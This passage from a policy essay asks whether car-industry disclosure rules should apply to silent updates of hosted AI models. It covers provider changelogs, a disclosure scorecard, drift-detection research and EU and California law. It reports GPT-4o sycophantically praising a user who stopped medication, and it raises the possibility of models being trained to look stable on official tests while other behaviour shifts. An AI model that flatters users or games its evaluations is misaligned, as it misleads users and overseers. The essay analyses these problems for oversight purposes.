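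By June 10 Anthropic had reversed the policy. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction but made it visible. Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, users would see a notice every time, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic recorded this in the changelog of the revised *System Card* (2026) on June 11.

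Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests by mistake. One reader of the essay reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. He said the work was so good that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

### DeepSeek's changing model behind one name

In all three cases, the provider later explained what it had done. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced its changes as it made them, but customers could easily miss them. Developers using its API could request a model called "deepseek-chat". This name was an alias, which stays the same while the provider changes the snapshot (a fixed version of a model) it points to.

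DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten releases under the alias "deepseek-chat" between May 17, 2024, and December 1, 2025. Some were small, such as the patch DeepSeek announced in September 2025 that corrected a tendency to mix Chinese and English. Others replaced the model with a much more capable one, as in December 2024, when the alias moved from version 2.5 to version 3. If a developer had built a product on the alias in May 2024, the model behind it would have changed nine times by the end of 2025 without any change to the developer's code. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias at another new model and gave three months' notice that it would retire the name.

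DeepSeek announced each change to its models, so these were not silent updates. GM, by contrast, hid the change to its ignition switch and kept the same part number. DeepSeek also had no fault to compensate anyone for, unless an upgrade broke something in a customer's product. Its announcements were of limited help in finding such problems because they mostly listed improved test scores and new features.

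A version number in a name doesn't always solve this. In September 2026, DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model and temporarily sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to version 4.1, which it also announced. Its current alias, "deepseek-flash", works the same way as the old one, and the model behind it changed in October 2026.

### How much providers disclose

There is no count of silent updates, just as there is no reliable count of secret warranties. Abraham and Bucknall instead measured how much companies publish about changes to their models, which is easier to observe. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It has four more about seven hosts, which are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run models for customers, often models built by other developers.

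One person scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary use of their APIs. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

Most providers publish a lot about their models, but users can't easily connect this information to the model they are using. Eight of the nine keep a changelog, and all nine put dates or version numbers in some of their model names. Five document a way to request a fixed snapshot, but only two list which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

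Safety tests have the same weakness. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't say whether they are the same. Anthropic came closest because it names a fixed snapshot and states that it ran its evaluations on the final version, but it still fell short because outsiders can't verify that the two match. The score of zero out of nine reflects a strict standard and doesn't mean that the companies' statements are false.

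Some of this information would be easy to provide. Among the hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision at which it stores each model's weights, which can affect the answers. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a new code.

The scorecard measures only disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company secretly changed anything, and a company with a high score could still do so. Abraham and Bucknall could not see system prompts, routing or most safety filters, which are some of the easiest things for a provider to change. Meta may have scored low partly because its API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure.

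### How outsiders can detect a change

An outsider can put the same questions to a model on two dates and compare the answers. Kirgis and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-5 under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed in two months. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so some difference will appear even if the provider has changed nothing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticized that study and similar ones for not stating how small a change they could detect.

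Kaplan's own method tests for drift in a model's disposition, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to accept being shut down. He used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. To create drift of a known strength, he trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He gave every copy three sets of questions. One set, on self-interest, had 30 questions in six wordings each and tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. Another AI model judged the answers.

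To measure the false alarm rate, Kaplan had 40 versions and configurations of the models answer everything twice and looked for differences between the two rounds, where there should have been none. The method wrongly found a difference in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on accepting oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about 2 false alarms in each set of 40.

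The method can also miss real changes. On self-interest, the smallest drift it could detect was about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning switched on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in the less consistent models. It would still miss one in five changes of those sizes. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

The harmful training had much less effect on Qwen's answers when the model reasoned first. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the acceptable answer on self-interest than a copy trained only on correct advice did.

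| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 (within the noise) | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 (within the noise) | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

At 75 percent, Qwen passed with reasoning on and clearly failed with it off, although the weights were identical. A few hundred words of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. Providers adjust reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Reducing it could expose a problem that had been in the weights for months, so Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off.

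Even training on correct medical advice made the models refuse harmful requests less often, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they suggest that a provider could unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards through a routine update.

Kaplan did not test closed models or real updates by providers. An outsider testing these would need answers saved from before the change. A difference between the old and new answers would show that behavior had changed, but not what the provider had done. The provider might also object to the testing. Six of the nine companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard either restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking.

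## Whether the car cases support a disclosure duty for AI models

### Where the two industries differ

A secret warranty helps only the owners who complain. When an AI provider corrects a model on its own servers, the correction usually reaches every user at once, including those who never noticed the fault. This is the main difference between the two industries. The best argument for the car laws is that owners can't claim money they don't know about, and that argument is weaker when applied to AI models.

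| | Secret warranty | GM's ignition switch | Change to a hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a known fault? | Yes | Yes | Only if the change is a patch |
| Who gets the fix? | Owners who complain | At first, only buyers of new cars | Usually every user at once |
| Who bears the cost? | The carmaker for owners who complain; the others pay for themselves | Drivers who still had the old switch | The provider pays for the fix; users bear any earlier losses |
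| Does the name or part number change? | Not at issue | No | Often not |
| Who can find out? | Owners who press their case or find a bulletin | Anyone who took two switches apart | The provider's staff, and users who saved earlier answers |

Claude Code is one exception because it runs on the developer's own computer. Anthropic delivered the fix for its caching bug in version 2.1.101, so anyone still using an older version presumably still had the bug and needed to hear about the fix as much as a car owner would.

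The ignition switch is a closer parallel to undisclosed model patches than the secret warranties are. GM changed the switch but kept the old part number, so investigators unknowingly compared cars with different switches. A researcher who tests an AI model in March and again in May under the same name can make the same mistake if the developer patched it in between. This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on who pays for a repair, and it applies even when the old version had no fault.

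### Which reasons for disclosure survive

Fixing a model does not correct what it produced before the fix. A developer who accepted edits from Claude Code while it was forgetting its own reasoning may still have the resulting errors in her product. The harm from GPT-4o could be more serious. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats a CNN report of a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and having a spiritual awakening. The model replied, "I am so proud of you." Someone who got such an answer has good reason to want to know that the company later withdrew the version that gave it. These users are in much the same position as car owners who paid for a repair before they heard of the free one, so the car cases support telling them.

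People also rely on a model's earlier behavior, and the car cases help less with this. A repaired car drives as its owner always expected, but an improved model may behave in ways its users don't expect. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site or transfer them. After eight months, the provider retrains it because new software on the hospitals' scanners has altered the images. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors have learned when to trust the old version, and four days after the update, a doctor who doesn't know about it misjudges a case. The provider can show that the system still met its standards, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had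 changed.

Businesses that build on a model have a similar problem on a larger scale, because one update can change the behavior of many products at once. A fixed snapshot protects them until the provider retires it. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

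The fourth reason for disclosure is that if a provider changes a model after testing it, the published safety evaluations in the model's system card may no longer describe what people are using, and outsiders can't check whether they do. The ignition switch case supports this argument well, because when a product changes but its label doesn't, all later evidence about it is harder to interpret.

Many AI updates don't correct a defect. The OECD.AI article reports an analysis of 143 changelogs from five companies, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It classed 61.1 percent of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, mostly because they added features, improved capabilities or made the model more widely available. Only 4.8 percent focused on safety and security. The 61.1 percent figure measures possible harm rather than harm that occurred. The companies had announced all of these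 updates, so the analysis can't show what silent ones are like.

Some changes deliberately make answers worse. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 shows how easily a company could alter answers on certain topics, or for one political party or even one person, without retraining the model. Such a targeted change would not reach every user at once, and it would be harder to detect than a secret warranty because the people affected would have no better-treated customers to compare themselves with. Forethought gives no example of a company targeting people in this way. It proposes that companies promise not to use such undisclosed interventions and that they publish a "system spec" covering the whole service as well as the model. The car laws offer little help because they apply only when a company decides to pay for a repair.

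### California's car rules applied to two AI cases

If California's law on adjustment programs also covered AI services, an AI company's duties would begin when it adopted a program to pay for repairing a condition that may substantially affect reliability or performance. The caching bug and GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably both count as such conditions.

It is less clear that either company had a program. Neither offered to pay for a repair that its customers would otherwise have bought. On a strict reading, Anthropic's only program was its reset of subscribers' usage limits, which it announced the same day, and OpenAI had none. On a looser reading, any free correction for all users is a program. The California Civil Code's exception for case-by-case adjustments wouldn't apply, because neither company chose which users to help.

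On the looser reading, Anthropic adopted its program on April 10, 2026, when it fixed the bug. It would have had until July 9 to write to every affected subscriber, meaning those who had returned to a session after more than an hour away, and until May 10 to tell its dealers. The nearest equivalent to a dealer is a company that builds products with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that Anthropic also listed as affected. Anthropic met both deadlines by publishing its explanation on April 23, although it did so in a post on its engineering blog rather than in a letter to each customer.

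OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o on April 27, 2025, so its deadline to notify users would have been July 26. It published its full account on May 2. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A message to them inside ChatGPT would have been the practical equivalent of first-class mail.

Both companies' explanations would therefore have met the 90-day deadline, but 90 days is far too long for software. The sycophantic version was in use for less than a week. Users most needed a notice when OpenAI released that version, and California's rules would not have required one then, because releasing a worse version of a product does not count as adopting a program to repair it.

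Reimbursement would also work poorly. California's law entitles owners to a refund of what they paid for the repair. For Claude Code, the closest equivalent is money a subscriber spent on extra usage because the bug had used up her allowance. She would have two years from the date of payment to file a claim, and Anthropic would have 21 business days to answer. This would help a customer who canceled in early April and so had no usage limit to reset, but it would not compensate her for the hours she spent correcting the model's mistakes. In the GPT-4o case, users had no repair to pay for. Anyone harmed by its advice would need a different legal claim, which California's law does not rule out.

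### What existing law would have required

Companies that offer general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following a code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025), they commit to keeping each model's documentation up to date and to giving relevant information to businesses that build on the model, but not to ordinary users. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models that pose systemic risk "and not AI systems", although companies must consider the context in which people use a model. Companies need to publish summaries of their safety reports only when this would reduce risks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

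The caching bug was in the program around the model, so the code probably didn't cover it. The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, but came three months before the code. A similar update today might require new documentation for business customers. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the EU's rules depend on terms such as "material" change without defining them, so even this is uncertain.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical tools. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a provider needs a new assessment if it changes the system's intended purpose or makes an unplanned change that affects compliance. A general chatbot or coding assistant normally isn't high-risk. Even the imaginary stroke system's update wouldn't require a new assessment, because the system stayed within its approved limits.

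The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These duties are now in effect, according to the National Law Review. But large developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, as long as they publish how they decide.

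SB 53 passed after the GPT-4o update and probably wouldn't have revealed the problem anyway. The report it requires must cover details like the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither requirement obliges a developer to disclose that a model has begun to flatter people. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, concentrates on similarly severe harms. The caching bug appeared after SB 53 passed, but it didn't modify a model or cause a critical safety incident as defined in the law, so Anthropic had nothing to report under the law.

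Consumer law comes closest to requiring disclosure. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. The company may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if it tells the consumer clearly, the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the consumer pays nothing extra.

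If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer, the company must give notice reasonably in advance. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. A fixed snapshot of an AI model could serve as the old version.

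Article 19 is nearly the opposite of California's car law. It exempts repairs that restore a service to standard and covers changes that go further. Under Article 19, OpenAI should probably have told European consumers about the April 2025 update, even though the company expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI would not have had to announce the rollback if it was needed to restore the promised service. For Claude Code, Article 19 might have required Anthropic to tell consumers about the intended change to how the program stored reasoning, but it could not have required advance notice of a bug that Anthropic didn't know about. The directive also protects only consumers, which excludes many professional developers.

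The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to publish information about security vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, although most of the act's duties don't apply until December 2027. The notice must describe the vulnerability and help users identify affected products. A maker can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix, if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. The act would not have covered either AI case, because neither involved a security vulnerability, but it is a precedent for requiring a company to disclose a fault it has already fixed.

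### Three proposals for deciding what to disclose

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A capability trigger applies when a model's test scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or when it gains a dangerous new ability. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of questions shift beyond a threshold. The provider must then update the documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the routing or the amount of computing used for each answer. The provider must then record the change publicly within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

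The drift trigger might well have caught GPT-4o's new tone. It would probably have missed the caching bug, which didn't affect the API and appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The component trigger clearly covers two of Anthropic's other changes, the lower reasoning effort and the limit on response length. But its list of components doesn't include how a program stores earlier reasoning, so the trigger might not have covered the change that caused the caching bug.

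Ferrario and Hatherley set a threshold for each use of a system. The provider chooses what to measure, such as accuracy or differences between groups of patients, and the results at time *t* form a list of numbers, m(*t*). If the results fall below the approved level, the provider must take stronger action, such as withdrawing the update. If they stay within it, the provider must still disclose the update when

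Δ(m(*t*₀), m(*tᵢ*)) > ε

Here *t*₀ is the date the system entered use, *tᵢ* is the date of the update, Δ measures the difference between the two sets of results, and ε is the threshold. The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute changes. Suppose the stroke system's accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93, and the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Then Δ is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09. If ε is 0.05, the provider must tell users, even though accuracy has improved.

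The rule compares each update with the original system, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a large change into small ones. But once a system has passed the threshold, almost every later update will trigger a notice unless the provider sets a new baseline. The rule also covers only changes that the provider measures. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could have followed the rule without disclosing anything.

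The OECD.AI article draws on research by the Future Society, a nonprofit, and sorts updates by type. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would need a full risk assessment. Minor performance improvements would need a simpler one or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The article's main example is GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the update that caused it looked like a minor improvement before release and might have escaped a full assessment. Anthropic intended the change that caused the caching bug as an efficiency improvement, so that change might have escaped too. The article's separate call for standard public documentation of all model changes would help more in both cases, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which updates will go wrong.

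### Objections and replies

If providers announced everything, users would soon stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley accept this and suggest different notices for different people. In their hospital example, doctors would see a short banner saying which recommendations might differ, while auditors would get a full record. The number of important notices might also be manageable, since OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. Smaller changes could go into a public log instead, which anyone could search after something goes wrong.

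Disclosure could also help attackers. If a provider explains how it blocked a way around its safety filters, people may try the same method on other models or look for gaps in the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this risk by allowing manufacturers to delay disclosure until users can install the fix. This suits AI services fairly well because a fix on the provider's servers reaches users immediately, though the details may stay dangerous for longer if other models have the same weakness. A provider can usually say at once that it has changed a safety filter and explain how later.

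The same distinction answers much of the concern about trade secrets. A log entry can give the date of a change to the system prompt without printing the prompt. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published reports. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An AI disclosure law could copy this rule to make it harder for companies to hide embarrassing changes by calling them trade secrets.

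Gaming is harder to prevent. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could train their models to stay stable on the official questions while their other behavior changed. Changing the questions regularly and keeping some of them private would reduce the problem but not remove it. Carmakers can avoid disclosure rules in a similar way. Ford's assistance policy fell outside California's notice rule because it never mentioned a particular part. Outside testing offers some protection, but many providers' terms discourage it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and news reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and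 notify the provider.

A badly designed duty could also discourage quick fixes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, and a rule requiring advance notice would have left users with the worse version for longer. The duty should let providers fix faults first and explain within days, rather than the 90 days California allows. Unlike a carmaker with a secret warranty, an AI provider that has already fixed its model for everyone saves no repair costs by keeping quiet, though it may still worry about its reputation and lawsuits.

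An AI law could reduce companies' fear of lawsuits by saying that a notice of a change is not in itself an admission of fault. California's car law has a narrower clause, which covers only dealers' showroom signs, not the letters that carmakers send to owners. The AI clause should still let courts use other evidence of what the company knew and when. If it also excluded internal records like GM's, it would protect the concealment that a disclosure law is supposed to prevent.
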